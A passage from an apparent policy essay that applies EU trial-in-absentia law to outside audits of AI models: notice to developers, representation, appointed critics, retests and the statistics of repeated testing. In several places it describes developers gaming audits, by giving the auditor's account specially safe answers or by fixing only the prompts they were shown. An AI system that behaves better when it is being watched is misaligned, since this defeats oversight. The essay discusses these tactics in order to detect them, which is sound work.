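- the findings, with their margin of error;
- the intended use, such as publication, a complaint or a submission to a named authority;
- the deadline for a reply, and a person who can answer questions or extend it;
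- the consequence of silence, which is that the auditor or authority will go ahead on the evidence it has.

### When to give notice

Giving a developer early notice of an audit could make the evidence worse. A developer that knows the date can change the model, or recognise the auditor's account and give it special treatment, whereas a defendant who knows the trial date cannot change what happened at the scene of the crime.

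An audit is more like a fine imposed through a written procedure, without a hearing, than a trial that begins with a summons. The 2009 reform covers such fines. Under the Council's rules, the question is whether the person learned, directly or through a competent representative, of the right to contest the case and the time limit for doing so. Similarly, a developer mainly needs a chance to dispute an audit's result before it takes effect, and seldom needs to be present during the tests.

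| Time of notice | What the developer can do | Main risk | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | Prevent mistakes in the set-up | It changes the model or singles out the auditor's account | Downloaded models, and tests that need the developer's technical advice |
| After testing, before publication | Correct the results and repair the fault | It presses for delay, or repairs only the examples it has seen | Most audits of public products |
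| Before recognition | Dispute the authority's intended use of the finding | Publication has already done some harm, and the model may have changed | Every finding that an authority means to treat as settled |

If the auditor has already downloaded the model, early notice does little harm, because the developer cannot alter the auditor's copy. It could also help, since the developer may point out a faulty setting before the auditor spends money on the tests.

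If a product runs on the developer's computers, the auditor should normally finish testing before telling the developer. If some advance notice is unavoidable, the auditor can keep it vague. Under the preamble to the 2009 reform, a trial date may at first be given as several possible dates within a short period. Similarly, an auditor could announce tests "between March and June" without naming the account it will use.

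Notifying the developer before an audit is recognised can also make up for earlier failures to notify it. InAbsentiEAW infers from *Tupikas* that a state has two chances to summon a defendant properly if its appeal court re-examines the merits. A regulator can likewise provide a second chance to notify the developer, provided that the regulator has not already made up its mind.

Before notifying the developer, auditors should save every answer and lodge a dated copy with someone independent, in case the developer then changes the system. They can also hold back some of the prompts. Suppose a chatbot failed on 30 of 500 prompts. The auditor divides the prompts into two random halves, with 15 failures in each, and shows the developer only one half. A month later, the chatbot fails on none of the prompts the developer saw and on 14 of the others. If the repair worked equally well on both halves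 and the prompts are independent, the chance of all 14 failures falling in the hidden half is less than one in 16,000, so the developer has almost certainly repaired the examples and left the underlying fault.

Holding back evidence is hard to reconcile with a defendant's right to detailed information. The auditor should therefore start by disclosing enough for the developer to respond properly, then show it the remaining prompts before an authority treats the finding as settled.

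### The precedent from software security

Security researchers have long handled a similar problem through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company, gives the company a set time to fix it and then publishes, normally even if the company has done nothing. The CERT Coordination Center usually allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw, and the Zero Day Initiative allows 120.

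The fixed deadline is the most useful part for AI auditors because it gives the company a real opportunity to respond but doesn't let it prevent publication by staying silent. In 2025 Project Zero also began testing a policy of announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected, without giving technical details. An AI auditor could likewise warn a school that a chatbot has a problem while the developer works on it.

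The periods themselves are harder to apply to AI audits, because they allow time for a repair as well as a reply. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged the leading models involved no flaw to repair, so a 90-day wait would only have made the result out of date. About 21 days suits findings like this. Up to 90 days makes sense where early publication would help others cause harm. If a chatbot is already giving dangerous advice to children, the auditor should publish the failure rate much sooner and keep the exact prompts private.

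AI also lacks some of the arrangements that security testing has for reporting flaws. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that security testers had rules on whom to tell and when, while reports of AI flaws were ad hoc. It was unclear, for example, whether someone who found a flaw in a model that other companies build on should tell those companies as well as the developer. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a scheme for coordinated flaw disclosure that includes an adjudication process, which would be valuable because developers and auditors may disagree about whether a behaviour is a flaw.

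### Models with no known developer

Sometimes an anonymous account uploads a model and nobody knows who made it. Courts have tried public notice in comparable situations. In 2017 Dutch prosecutors used Facebook to summon ten suspected jihadists believed to be in Syria or Iraq. NL Times' *Two suspected Dutch jihadists respond to Prosecutor's Facebook summons to court* (2017) reports that the post, aimed at men aged 18 to 30 around Mosul, got 10,380 clicks, and that two of the suspects responded.

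The two responses proved something about those two men, but the clicks were no evidence about the other eight. An auditor can similarly message the account that uploaded the model, post on the model's page and ask the hosting platform to forward a notice. If nobody answers, the authority should record that the attempt failed rather than treat the developer as informed. It can still act on the finding if a second organisation downloads the same files and gets the same result. An anonymous developer also has less commercial reputation to lose than a named one.

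### Modified copies

Anyone can retrain an open model, remove its safeguards or compress it to run on cheaper hardware, and publish the new version under a similar name. The auditor should notify whoever made the changes and whoever offers the modified product, and should run the decisive tests on the original as well. If the original also fails, the auditor should notify its developer too; otherwise, the auditor should state in the report that the finding concerns only the modified copy.

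The AI Act will often not identify a responsible contact for the copy. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a person who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most modifications take far less.

### Findings too dangerous to send widely

The auditor can send the developer's press office, sales team and subsidiaries a short notice that names the model, the type of danger and the deadline. Dangerous details, such as a prompt that makes the model explain how to produce a toxin, should go only to a verified security contact over an encrypted channel. Companies that have built products on the model need to know what to switch off, but not how to reproduce the attack.

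Sometimes an auditor will not trust the developer either. A government institute may refuse to send a company in a rival country a reliable method for getting the company's model to attack computer networks. The institute could then give the details to the receiving authority alone and tell the developer what it has withheld. The authority should have an independent team repeat the test, and should not hold the developer's silence against it, because the developer could not check the claim.

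## Whether anyone spoke for the developer

A developer that knows about an audit may stay out of it but still want someone to answer on its behalf. Article 4a(1)(b), the condition on legal representation, covers defendants who make a similar choice. They must have known of the trial, given a lawyer a mandate and been "indeed defended" by that lawyer. Under the Council of the European Union's preamble, either the defendant or the state may have chosen and paid for the lawyer. In both cases, the defendant must have deliberately chosen to be represented instead of attending.

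### Lawyers without a mandate

The article accepts lawyers appointed by the state, but only if the defendant has instructed them. *Improving Mutual Recognition of European Arrest Warrants*, the InAbsentiEAW study of six member states by Brodersen, Glerum and Klip, traces this requirement to the negotiations in 2008. Some governments wanted to delete the word "mandate", but it stayed because without it a person could count as defended by a lawyer they had neither chosen nor been in contact with.

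The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has ruled twice in the case of IR, whom Bulgarian prosecutors accused of joining a criminal gang to commit tax offences. IR hired a lawyer during the investigation and gave the authorities an address, but nobody could find him when the Bulgarian court tried to summon him. That court appointed a lawyer, who failed to reach him and withdrew, and later appointees could not reach him either. According to *An accused person who cannot be located may be tried* (2022), the CJEU's press release on the first ruling, Bulgaria could try IR in his absence but would in principle owe him a fresh hearing. In the second ruling, *Stangalov* (2025), the CJEU explained that a court-appointed lawyer who has no contact with the defendant does not appear to be a "mandated lawyer".

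In *Kachev*, also from 2025, a court-appointed lawyer attended the whole trial of a Bulgarian man accused of theft. According to Fair Trials' *CJEU clarification on trial in absentia*, even a lawyer who does this has a mandate only if the defendant entrusted that lawyer with representing them at that trial. Both cases concern the 2016 directive on trials within a single state, but its wording is close to Article 4a's, and Kanstinger notes that the CJEU reasoned by analogy with *Kachev* when it decided *Höldermann*.

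The European Court of Human Rights has been similarly strict in three cases that Brodersen and colleagues cite. In *Seliwiak v. Poland* (2009), a state-appointed lawyer prepared an appeal and attended the hearing, but this was not enough because the defendant did not know about the appointment and could not give instructions. In *Shkalla v. Albania* (2011), the defendant's father had chosen the lawyer, which did not prove that the son knew of the case. In *Hokkeling v. the Netherlands* (2017), Hokkeling's lawyer actively defended him on appeal, but the Court still found a violation because Hokkeling was in custody in Norway and had repeatedly asked the Dutch court to wait until he could attend.

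AI developers could face similar situations. A trade association that defends its members' products has no mandate from a particular developer unless that developer gives it one. If a developer asks to take part itself in three weeks, an authority cannot satisfy this condition by appointing an expert to speak for the developer tomorrow.

### When and how to give a mandate

In 2019, Brodersen and colleagues thought it might be enough for a defendant to know in general terms that a trial was coming. *Höldermann* has since required notice of the date and place, though the defendant can receive it after giving a lawyer the mandate. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest May 2026* (2026) points out that a defendant who instructs a lawyer to lodge an appeal cannot yet know when the court will hear it. Kanstinger adds that requiring notice before the mandate might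 have forced defendants to renew a general mandate each time a court fixed a date.

A developer could therefore authorise its standing contact for audit notices to contest the findings as well.

States differ on how a lawyer proves a mandate. In Belgium and the Netherlands, the lawyer's own statement is enough, while Poland expects a signed declaration or an oral one that the court records. Germany has reportedly asked the Netherlands for an express power of attorney that does not exist in Dutch law. Brodersen and colleagues find it understandable but "conceptually wrong" for a state to apply its own formalities in this way. A regulator should be just as flexible about form. An email in which a senior employee names the representative and sets out what they may decide is enough.

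### Representing a company

The condition is hard to apply to companies, because a company can act only through people. When a developer's head of safety answers an auditor's letter, there is no useful difference between attending and being represented. A detailed reply also means the developer has taken part to some extent. The condition is most useful when a developer refuses to open its model to the auditor but authorises someone to contest the report.

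The representative must also have defended the developer. In Colozza's case, the lawyer appointed at the final sitting simply agreed with the prosecutor, and a representative who only sends a letter that "reserves all rights" provides no better defence. An authority should check that the representative received the findings and the supporting data in time to dispute them. The representative need not contest everything, and may concede that the result is right if the developer has authorised that.

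If all these conditions are met, the developer cannot fairly complain later that nobody heard its side. But even a skilled representative cannot make up for evidence that the developer has withheld.

### Refusing to hear an absent party's lawyer

A court can also make the opposite mistake by refusing to hear an absent defendant's willing lawyer. Dieter Krombach was a German doctor whose French stepdaughter died at his home in Germany in 1982. German prosecutors closed the case, but her father, André Bamberski, pursued it in France. A Paris court ordered Krombach to attend in person. He stayed away and instructed lawyers to represent him. The court refused to hear them because French law then allowed no defence counsel for a defendant who disobeyed such an order. In 1995 it sentenced him to 15 years in prison and ordered him to pay Bamberski 350,000 francs.

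Bamberski tried to enforce the payment in Germany under the convention that preceded the Brussels I rules. In *Krombach v Bamberski* (2000), the CJEU held that German courts could refuse on grounds of public policy, because the French court had denied Krombach any defence unless he appeared. The following year, the European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Article 6 in *Krombach v. France*. It held that states may discourage defendants from staying away, but that depriving them of a lawyer is a disproportionate way to do so. France replaced the procedure in 2004. Krombach's lawyers might not have changed the result, since a French court convicted him again in 2011 when he was present, but the judges in 1995 could not have known that.

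An auditor would make the same mistake by refusing to read a developer's comments until the developer gave it access to the model. The auditor can check a comment such as "your program scored refusals as failures" against its own files, even if the company seems unfair in criticising the audit while keeping its records closed. If the developer claims that secret internal tests show a lower failure rate, the auditor can reasonably give that claim little weight, at least until the developer produces the tests.

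A receiving authority should ask whether the auditor refused any comments from the developer or its representative. If so, the authority can usually correct this by reading the comments and getting the auditor's reply before relying on the finding.

### What an appointed critic could do

If nobody has spoken for the developer, the authority could appoint an expert to look for mistakes in the audit. The expert would have no mandate from the developer, so the appointment could not satisfy the condition on representation. But it would serve accuracy, which was the other reason the European Court of Human Rights gave in *Sejdovic* for wanting the defendant present.

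The critic would need the auditor's prompts, answers, settings and scoring instructions. With these, a competent statistician or AI evaluator could do a good deal:

| Subject | What the critic can do | What only the developer can add |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Check how the auditor chose the prompts and whether they were independent | How often real users send such requests |
| Scoring | Rescore the failures and a sample of the passes | Usually nothing |
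| Settings | Compare them with the developer's published advice | Unpublished settings, and the version that ran on the test dates |
| Refusals | Recalculate the result with refusals counted differently | Whether the model or a filter refused |
| Inferences | Identify conclusions that go beyond the evidence | Internal test results that support or contradict them |

In the invented audit, the auditor reported that a chatbot wrote a phishing email in response to 30 of 500 requests. Suppose the critic rereads all 30 apparent failures and rejects six because the chatbot had written a warning about phishing instead. The critic then rereads 100 of the 470 passes, chosen at random, and finds no missed failures. One person could reread these 130 answers in a day or two. With 95% confidence, at most 12 of the 470 passes are really failures, so the correct count is between 24 and 36, or 4.8% to 7.2%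 of the answers. The auditor's 6% was about right, and a company's claim of less than 1% would still be wrong.

The critic may raise an objection that the developer never thought of, but cannot consent to anything on the developer's behalf, including accepting the finding or giving up the chance of a retest. Polish law has a similar rule for state-appointed lawyers, who may appeal without the client's agreement but need the client's explicit consent to waive an appeal.

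The critic should also write to the developer, which may prefer a technical conversation to a formal reply. In Romania, a state-appointed lawyer who contacts the defendant may become the defendant's chosen lawyer. A developer could likewise expressly authorise the critic to speak for it. The critic would then represent the developer, and the authority should no longer treat the critic's advice as independent.

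### Similar roles in courts and science

British special advocates come closest to this role. Since 1997, the government's law officers have appointed security-cleared lawyers to represent the interests of people who may not see secret evidence against them, for example in deportation cases. After seeing the evidence, the advocate generally cannot discuss the case with the person affected. In *A and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that special advocates could test the evidence, but found this useful only if the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give them effective instructions. For an AI audit, this is a good reason to send the findings to the developer even after appointing a critic.

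The work of court-appointed experts is closer to the critic's. Under Rule 706 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge can appoint an expert, whose findings go to both sides and whom either side may cross-examine. American judges seldom use this power. A neutral expert's opinion can carry so much weight that it effectively decides the case. The critic's report could have the same effect, so an authority should let the auditor answer it.

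Scientific journals provide some evidence that a specialist critic helps. Medical journals often send papers to a statistical reviewer as well as to reviewers who know the disease. In a randomised trial at the Spanish journal *Medicina Clínica*, which Cobo and colleagues published in 2007, adding a statistical reviewer improved the quality of the papers. However, the researchers who submitted those papers could answer questions and revise their work, and the trial measured how well they reported it rather than whether their conclusions were true.

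AI companies have begun to invite criticism of their own safety reports. When Anthropic published a pilot report in 2025 on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, it also published reviews by an internal team and by METR. METR agreed with the conclusion but disputed parts of the argument. Those reviewers were looking for reasons to doubt a reassuring conclusion, and the developer was fully involved. If an audit made without the developer reached an adverse conclusion, a critic would instead have to look for errors that made the model seem worse than it was.

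### Whether a critic is worth the cost

The best argument for having a critic is that everyone else may want the finding to be right. The auditor has published it, and the authority may already have announced an inquiry. When the developer is absent, nobody has a reason to spend two days rereading answers.

However, appointing a critic could make a weak audit look properly tested. The drafters of Article 4a kept the word "mandate" because of this danger, and it would be worse if the authority kept appointing the same agreeable expert. Suitable people are also scarce, and many have worked for AI companies. Developers might stay away more often if public money paid someone to find the auditor's mistakes for them.

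Delay is a smaller problem for a simple chatbot audit, where a critic would probably need less than a week. Delay could be serious for tests such as the simulated network attack on Kimi K3, because each run produces a long record and repeating runs is expensive. An authority might do better to pay for a rerun, which can reveal faulty equipment or an altered model that a critic working from documents would miss. But a rerun with the same prompts and scoring rules repeats any fault in them. A rerun therefore suits a standard benchmark score, but an audit that depends on someone's judgement of what counts as a harmful answer is better checked by a critic.

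An authority can file an audit, open an inquiry or send the developer questions without a critic. It should not delay a provisional measure against a dangerous product to wait for one, though a critic can examine the audit while the measure is in force. The expense of a critic is easiest to justify when the authority intends to treat an adverse finding as settled and no authorised representative has contested it. The authority should then choose the critic itself, check the critic for conflicts of interest as it does the auditor, and publish the criticism with the auditor's reply.

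When an audit's findings favour the developer, the authority should ask the critic to argue that the auditor missed something, and allow a few hours to try requests the auditor left out. If the auditor reports that a chatbot refused every dangerous request, for example, a critic defending the developer's interests would have nothing to dispute.

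## A fresh examination, and when it may be refused

A critic can find mistakes in an auditor's files, but sometimes only a new test can show whether the result was right. The last two conditions in Article 4a also rely on a second examination. They allow the surrender of someone who had no notice of the trial and no lawyer at it, because another court can still hear the case.

### Two routes to a retrial

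Article 4a(1)(c) covers people who have received the judgment and have either accepted it or not requested a retrial or an appeal by the deadline.

Article 4a(1)(d) covers people who have not yet received the judgment. They are surrendered before any retrial, and the warrant must state how many days they will have to request one. In the preamble, the Council of the European Union explains that this condition is for cases in which the authorities could not reach the person, "in particular because he or she sought to evade justice", so even a fugitive can be surrendered on these terms.

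The preamble also gives three marks of a real retrial or appeal:

- The defendant has the right to be present.
- The court re-examines the merits, including fresh evidence.
- The proceedings can reverse the original decision.

An appeal limited to points of law would therefore not qualify, because the judges would not look at the facts again.

Surrendering people before their retrial is hard on them, since they may have to wait for it in prison. The Council added some protection. People who had received no official information about the case can ask for a copy of the judgment before surrender, but this does not delay the surrender or start the time limit for requesting a retrial. After surrender, the issuing state must review their detention regularly or on request, and begin the retrial "within due time".

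Acceptance under Article 4a(1)(c) has to be genuine. In *Höldermann*, SO had asked to serve his Polish sentence in Germany. Kanstinger reports that the CJEU, applying the matching condition in the law on transferring sentences, did not regard this request in itself as giving up a right to challenge the conviction. A developer may likewise repair a model after an audit, or withdraw it from sale, without agreeing that the audit was right, perhaps only to stop bad publicity. An authority that wants to rely on a developer's acceptance should get it in writing from someone who can decide for the company.

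### What the convicted person must be told

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *VB II* (2025) gives the fullest account of what an absent defendant must be told afterwards. Bulgarian prosecutors accused VB of belonging to a gang that grew and sold drugs. He disappeared before the police came to arrest the suspects, and nobody formally told him the charges. Under Bulgarian law, a person convicted in their absence had six months from learning of the verdict to ask the Supreme Court of Cassation to reopen the case. No rule required anyone to tell them about this right, and the request failed if they missed the hearing on it without a valid reason.

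The CJEU accepted that a state may make people request a new trial from a separate court. This looks like the offer that Germany rejected in Sejdovic's case, but there is an important difference. The separate court must grant a new trial whenever the conditions for trying the person in their absence were not met, and it cannot refuse for any other reason. The procedure must also meet these requirements:

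- When people learn of the conviction, or shortly afterwards, they receive a full copy of the judgment and easily understandable information about the right to a new trial and how to request one.
- The court decides quickly and considers whether the person needs to stay in detention meanwhile.
- The person can argue for a new trial directly or through a lawyer, but need not attend. Otherwise, people still at liberty would have to give themselves up just to make the request.

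A developer similarly needs the whole audit report, since it could not find a mistake in the settings from a press summary. It also needs to know whom to ask for a retest, by when and on what grounds. The authority should consider the request without first insisting on access to the model, since the two sides can agree on access later.

The CJEU added that these rules also apply to acquittals, because the right to attend a trial does not depend on its outcome. Few developers will ask for a retest of a favourable finding, just as few acquitted people will want another trial, so the authority should arrange the retest itself.

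### When a defendant loses the right to a new trial

On the same day, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Stangalov* on defendants who run away. The defendant, IR, had received preliminary charges and given the authorities an address before he disappeared. Bulgarian law denied a new trial to anyone who absconded at that stage. The court held that absconding alone does not justify refusing a new trial. A state may treat a defendant as informed of the trial if "precise and objective indicia" show that he knew he would face trial and deliberately avoided the official notice. Delivery of the trial papers to the address IR had given could count as such evidence, provided that the final charges matched the preliminary ones and the authorities had made reasonable efforts to find him.

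Even then, IR would keep his right to a new trial unless someone had warned him in time that the court could try him in his absence, or a lawyer with a mandate had represented him.

*Kachev*, decided four months later, applied these rules to a defendant who had broken an order. According to Fair Trials, the Bulgarian authorities charged him with aggravated theft, ordered him not to leave his home and required him to sign a police register periodically. He gave them an address and a telephone number. By the time of the trial, he had gone, and relatives said he was working in Germany. The court telephoned him, checked border records and asked the police to look for him, then sentenced him to a year in prison. The police arrested him a few weeks later, and he asked for a new trial.

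The CJEU held that a state may refuse one in a case like this if all of the following are true:

- The authorities tried to tell him the date and place of the trial, but he had absconded in breach of the order.
- The indictment and the notice of the trial reached the address he had given, and the charges matched those he already knew about.
- A court-appointed lawyer represented him throughout the trial.
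- He had either received a timely warning about the consequences of staying away or clearly given that lawyer a mandate.

Fair Trials says that the authorities must use every available means to find the defendant. The summary in eucrim's *Case C-135/25 PPU* instead refers to "reasonable means", which fits *Stangalov* better.

The requirement that the charges match is useful for AI audits. A developer that ignored a notice about tests on planning violence should still be able to get a retest of a finding that its chatbot gives worse advice to women.

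### How to prove that someone was hiding

Police in Rome arrested a man known as CV in April 2022, reportedly in the act of a violent robbery, so he knew what they suspected him of. Kokott (2026) describes what followed in *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott*, her advice to the CJEU in *Casotta*. CV told a judge that he lived at a soup kitchen for the poor. After his release, the police left papers there twice, and staff promised to put them in his mailbox. Officers telephoned him on three days without success. His lawyer could not find him either and withdrew. In February 2023 his mother told officials in Sicily that he no longer lived with her. Four months later, the police gave her the papers anyway, recording her as his "cohabiting mother". The Rome court concluded that he knew about the trial and sentenced him to five years and three months in prison.

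Italian case law allows courts to refuse a new trial only on direct proof that the defendant deliberately avoided learning of the proceedings. The appeal court in Rome complained that, in practice, this required a statement from the defendant himself. It wanted to be able to infer evasion from gross negligence, or from CV's apparent acceptance that he might never receive the papers.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in April 2026 that precise and objective indicia are enough under EU law, without direct proof. But EU law sets only minimum standards, so Italy may require more. Kokott had advised that national courts must be free to weigh all the circumstances, including CV's homelessness, but the Court did not impose that requirement. According to Kanstinger, the Court also rejected the argument that CV was abusing his rights. His more generous right to a new trial came from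 Italian law, so he could not abuse EU law by using it.

For AI audits, precise and objective evidence is the better standard. An outsider will hardly ever obtain direct proof, such as an internal email telling staff to hide from an auditor, but an unanswered message proves very little. It would be much more convincing if a company replied to the auditor's notice and closed only the auditor's accounts the next day, or if those accounts received different answers from ordinary ones over many trials.

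Kokott also doubted that the Italian courts had acted quickly enough. CV applied for a new trial in December 2024, but the appeal court did not refer its questions to the CJEU until January 2026, when he had already served a significant part of his sentence. If retesting an AI model took as long, the developer would often have replaced the model by then.

The CJEU and Kokott disagreed about whether the victim, who had not formally joined the case, should hear about CV's request and be able to comment. Kokott thought so, because a victim sometimes knows whether a defendant was hiding. The CJEU held that EU law did not require this, since the request concerned CV's absence and not the robbery. Similarly, an authority can decide whether to grant a retest after hearing only the developer and the auditor. If it grants one, it should also accept evidence from people the product has harmed, such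 as saved conversations with a chatbot.

### Designing the retest

A retest can have all three features of a retrial. The developer can take part by proposing settings, watching the tests and commenting on the scoring. It can also bring fresh evidence, such as internal test results. The authority must be willing to reverse the finding, and should show this by writing down in advance which results would lead it to do so.

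Because developers change their models, a retest can confirm or reverse the first finding only if it uses the version the auditor tested. For a downloadable model, the auditor can keep a copy and publish a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. With a closed model, only the developer can keep the old version. It should keep that version, along with its filters and hidden instructions, from the day it receives notice of the findings. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This is a good start, but the weights alone will not recreate the product.

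If a developer deletes the tested version after receiving notice, the authority should not hold the missing retest against the auditor. If the version was gone before the notice arrived, neither side is at fault. The authority can then test the current version, but the result is a separate finding about a different model.

The auditor and developer can settle some disputes from logs, without new tests. The auditor should hand over each prompt and answer with its time and settings, which the developer can check against its own server records. Suppose the records show that a backup model produced 40 of the 500 answers the auditor collected. The auditor can then recalculate the result without those 40, or explain that they belong in it because ordinary users also receive the backup model's answers.

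The retest should include both the original prompts and new ones drawn from the same pool. Repeating the original prompts checks the auditor's measurement, and the new ones test whether the result holds beyond the examples the developer has seen. The developer can know how the new prompts were chosen, but should not see them until the tests are over. Ideally, the authority's own laboratory or an unconnected organisation would run the retest, because the result could affect the auditor's reputation and the developer's sales. If nobody else has the skill or equipment, the auditor can run the tests while the developer's engineers watch.

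### Deadlines and costs

Defendants have thirty days to request a new trial in Italy and six months in Bulgaria. Thirty days is long enough for an AI developer to request a retest, especially if it has already seen a draft of the findings. The authority could allow another thirty days for the retest, with an extension for slow and expensive tests such as the simulated network attack on Kimi K3. If the authority causes a delay, the developer should not suffer for it, and the finding should remain unsettled until the retest is complete.

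Article 4a does not deal with costs. If nobody notified the developer of the audit, the authority should pay for the retest or ask the auditor to contribute, because the retest makes up for their failure to give notice. A developer that received proper notice and stayed away could reasonably pay, with a refund if the retest reverses the finding. Similarly, Article 15 of Regulation 2019/1020 allows member states to let authorities recover testing costs from the company responsible for a non-compliant product.

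The developer should pay the authority for the retest, and the authority should then pay the tester, so that the developer isn't hiring its own examiner. A student or small charity that has published an open model may be unable to afford the fee, so the authority should waive it for them.

### Whether the first finding stands meanwhile

A person convicted in their absence may have to serve the sentence while they seek a new trial. Under Bulgarian law, for example, enforcement continues unless the court suspends it. This is for practical reasons, as the person may disappear again and the court could not then retry them in their presence.

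An AI company has offices and a product on sale, so it is much easier to find. The authority can usually hold the retest before it treats an adverse finding as settled. Meanwhile, the audit can stay on file and any inquiry can continue. A public buyer with a deadline can take the finding into account, but it should tell the bidder that the result is under review.

Dangerous products may require faster action, which EU law already allows. Under Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, an authority must normally give a company at least ten working days to comment before it imposes a measure. If the matter is too urgent for that, for instance because of a risk to health or safety, the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The authority must also state its exact grounds and tell the company how, and by when, it can challenge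 the decision.

Article 94 of the AI Act extends these rights to providers of general-purpose AI models by applying Article 18 to them with any necessary adjustments (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 94*). Providers also keep any more specific rights under the act. For example, when the Commission is considering a fine, a provider can respond to the preliminary findings and submit supporting evidence. The preamble to the implementing regulation on EUR-Lex says it should do so "succinctly in writing".

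A hearing under Article 18 has two of the three features of a retrial, because the company can take part and the authority can change its decision. It lacks the third, a fresh examination, because the company can offer new evidence but nobody has to test the product again. A hearing is enough if the complaint is that the auditor tested the wrong version, because the records will show which version it tested. But if the company says its chatbot does not help people plan attacks, somebody has to test the chatbot again. An authority that has acted urgently on an outside audit should therefore offer a retest as part of its review.

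The urgent measure can remain in force during the retest if the possible harm is serious enough. A two-week restriction is easy to defend for a chatbot that appears to help 13-year-olds plan violence, but much harder to defend for one restricted because it scored badly in mathematics.

### Three chances to pass

An authority also has to decide how many retests a developer can have. Suppose an unsafe chatbot has a 20% chance of passing any one test. In three independent tests, it has about a 49% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.8³), and its developer could publish that pass without mentioning the other results. With ten tests, the chance rises to 89%.

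An auditor can also exploit repetition, because a safe chatbot with a 5% chance of failing each test has a 14% chance of failing at least one of three.

The two sides should therefore agree on the number of tests beforehand and publish every result. If the unsafe chatbot had to pass at least two of three tests, its chance of succeeding would fall to about 10%. A better chatbot, with a 90% chance of passing each test, would succeed about 97% of the time. A single larger test can distinguish the two chatbots just as well and is simpler to organise.

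This arithmetic assumes the tests are independent, which they would not be if all three used the same prompts and the chatbot gave nearly the same answers each time.

### From 30 failures to 10

In the invented phishing audit, a chatbot wrote the email in response to 30 of 500 requests. Suppose it does so for only 10 of 500 in the retest, so the failure rate falls from 6% to 2%, and the developer says the first audit was wrong.

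A standard comparison of two proportions tests whether chance could explain the fall. If the true rate were the same both times, the best estimate of it would be 4% (40 failures in 1,000), and two samples of 500 would typically differ by about 1.24 percentage points (the standard error). The actual difference is 4 points, or about 3.2 standard errors (*z*). Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in only about one in 800 pairs of audits.

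So something else probably changed, and the authority should find out what before deciding who was right. It can run both sets of prompts on both versions of the chatbot, using settings the auditor and developer have agreed on. The table gives idealised failure counts per 500 requests, and real results would vary around them.

| Explanation | Old version, old prompts | Old version, new prompts | New version, old prompts | New version, new prompts | What happens to the first finding |
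|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer repaired the fault | 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 | It stands for the old version only |
| The developer repaired only the examples it had seen | 30 | 30 | 10 | 30 | It stands for both versions |
| The new prompts are easier | 30 | 10 | 30 | 10 | It stands for the old prompts, and the authority asks which set is closer to real use |
| The first audit used a wrong setting | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | The authority corrects it to 2% |

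In every row, the developer could truthfully announce 10 failures in 500, but the audit was wrong only in the last row.

Even after the retest, a company's claim that its chatbot fails less than 1% of the time would look doubtful, because ten failures in 500 give a 95% interval of about 1.1% to 3.6%.

If the fall had been smaller, with 22 failures in the retest, chance could easily explain it. Even with an unchanged failure rate, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in four. If nothing else had changed, the authority could then combine the two tests and estimate the failure rate at about 5.2%.

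### Silence, refusal and obstruction

A developer that took no part in an audit may have forfeited its right to a retest, depending on why it was absent and what it had been told.

| What the developer did | Closest criminal case | Effect on a retest |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reply, and nobody can show that the notice arrived | Colozza, whom the court never reached | It keeps the right to one |
| Did not reply after receiving the final report and a clear offer of a retest | Article 4a(1)(c) | The right ends at the deadline |
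| Openly declined to help an auditor who could not compel it | A defendant who knows of the trial and stays away | It can still have one, but may have to pay |
| Broke a legal duty to take part, after a warning | *Kachev* | The authority may refuse one |
| Interfered with the tests | No close equivalent | The authority may refuse one, and should check the result by other means |

Openly declining an audit is the easiest conduct to misjudge. A defendant who runs away disobeys a court, whereas a company that turns down a university team usually breaks no rule. It may be protecting trade secrets or users' data, or may think the team's method is poor. Its refusal applies only to that audit and is not evidence of whether the model is safe. The company may also be willing to cooperate with a regulator that can keep its information confidential.

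There is a case for being stricter, because if refusing had no consequences, developers could ignore every audit, wait for the result and ask for a retest only when they disliked it. Charging them for the retest and setting a short deadline reduce that temptation. The developer will also already have faced the effects of the published finding.

Interference is different because it can corrupt the evidence. If a company recognises the auditor's account and sends it unusually safe answers, a favourable result is worthless. The authority should discard it and repeat the test through accounts the company cannot identify. Any failures the audit found despite the interference still count, and the real failure rate may be higher.

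The authority should still be able to order a retest when the developer has lost the right to one. A wrong finding can lead a school to drop a good chatbot or choose a worse one, which harms pupils even if the developer behaved badly. If the authority seriously doubts a result, it should run the test again.

### Terms of service that forbid testing

If a company's terms of service forbid users to bypass safeguards or reverse-engineer the product, it could argue that it has already refused to take part in any audit that does so.

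Such a term is a poor substitute for an answer, because the company wrote it for all its users before it knew about the audit, and the term does not address the findings. It cannot be a waiver either, because the company has not considered what it would be giving up in this case.

Enforcement is better evidence, but it can be misleading too. An automated system may suspend an account for sending 500 requests for phishing emails when nobody at the company knows the account belongs to an auditor. The auditor should explain who it is and ask for the account back. If the company then says no, it has openly refused. If it also sends a letter threatening to sue unless the auditor withdraws the report, it is trying to obstruct the audit, and the authority can put the letter on file.

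Other software companies have gone further. After the computer scientist David DeWitt published tests in 1983 that made Oracle's database look slow, Oracle began forbidding customers to publish performance results without its permission. A developer with a similar term in its contracts could allow favourable audits to be published and block the rest. So when an authority receives a favourable report published with the developer's permission, it should ask whether the developer has refused permission for others.

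An auditor's breach of the terms does not make the chatbot's answers less accurate, so it is no reason to exclude them. The company can still raise the breach with the auditor.

### When a developer has a duty to take part

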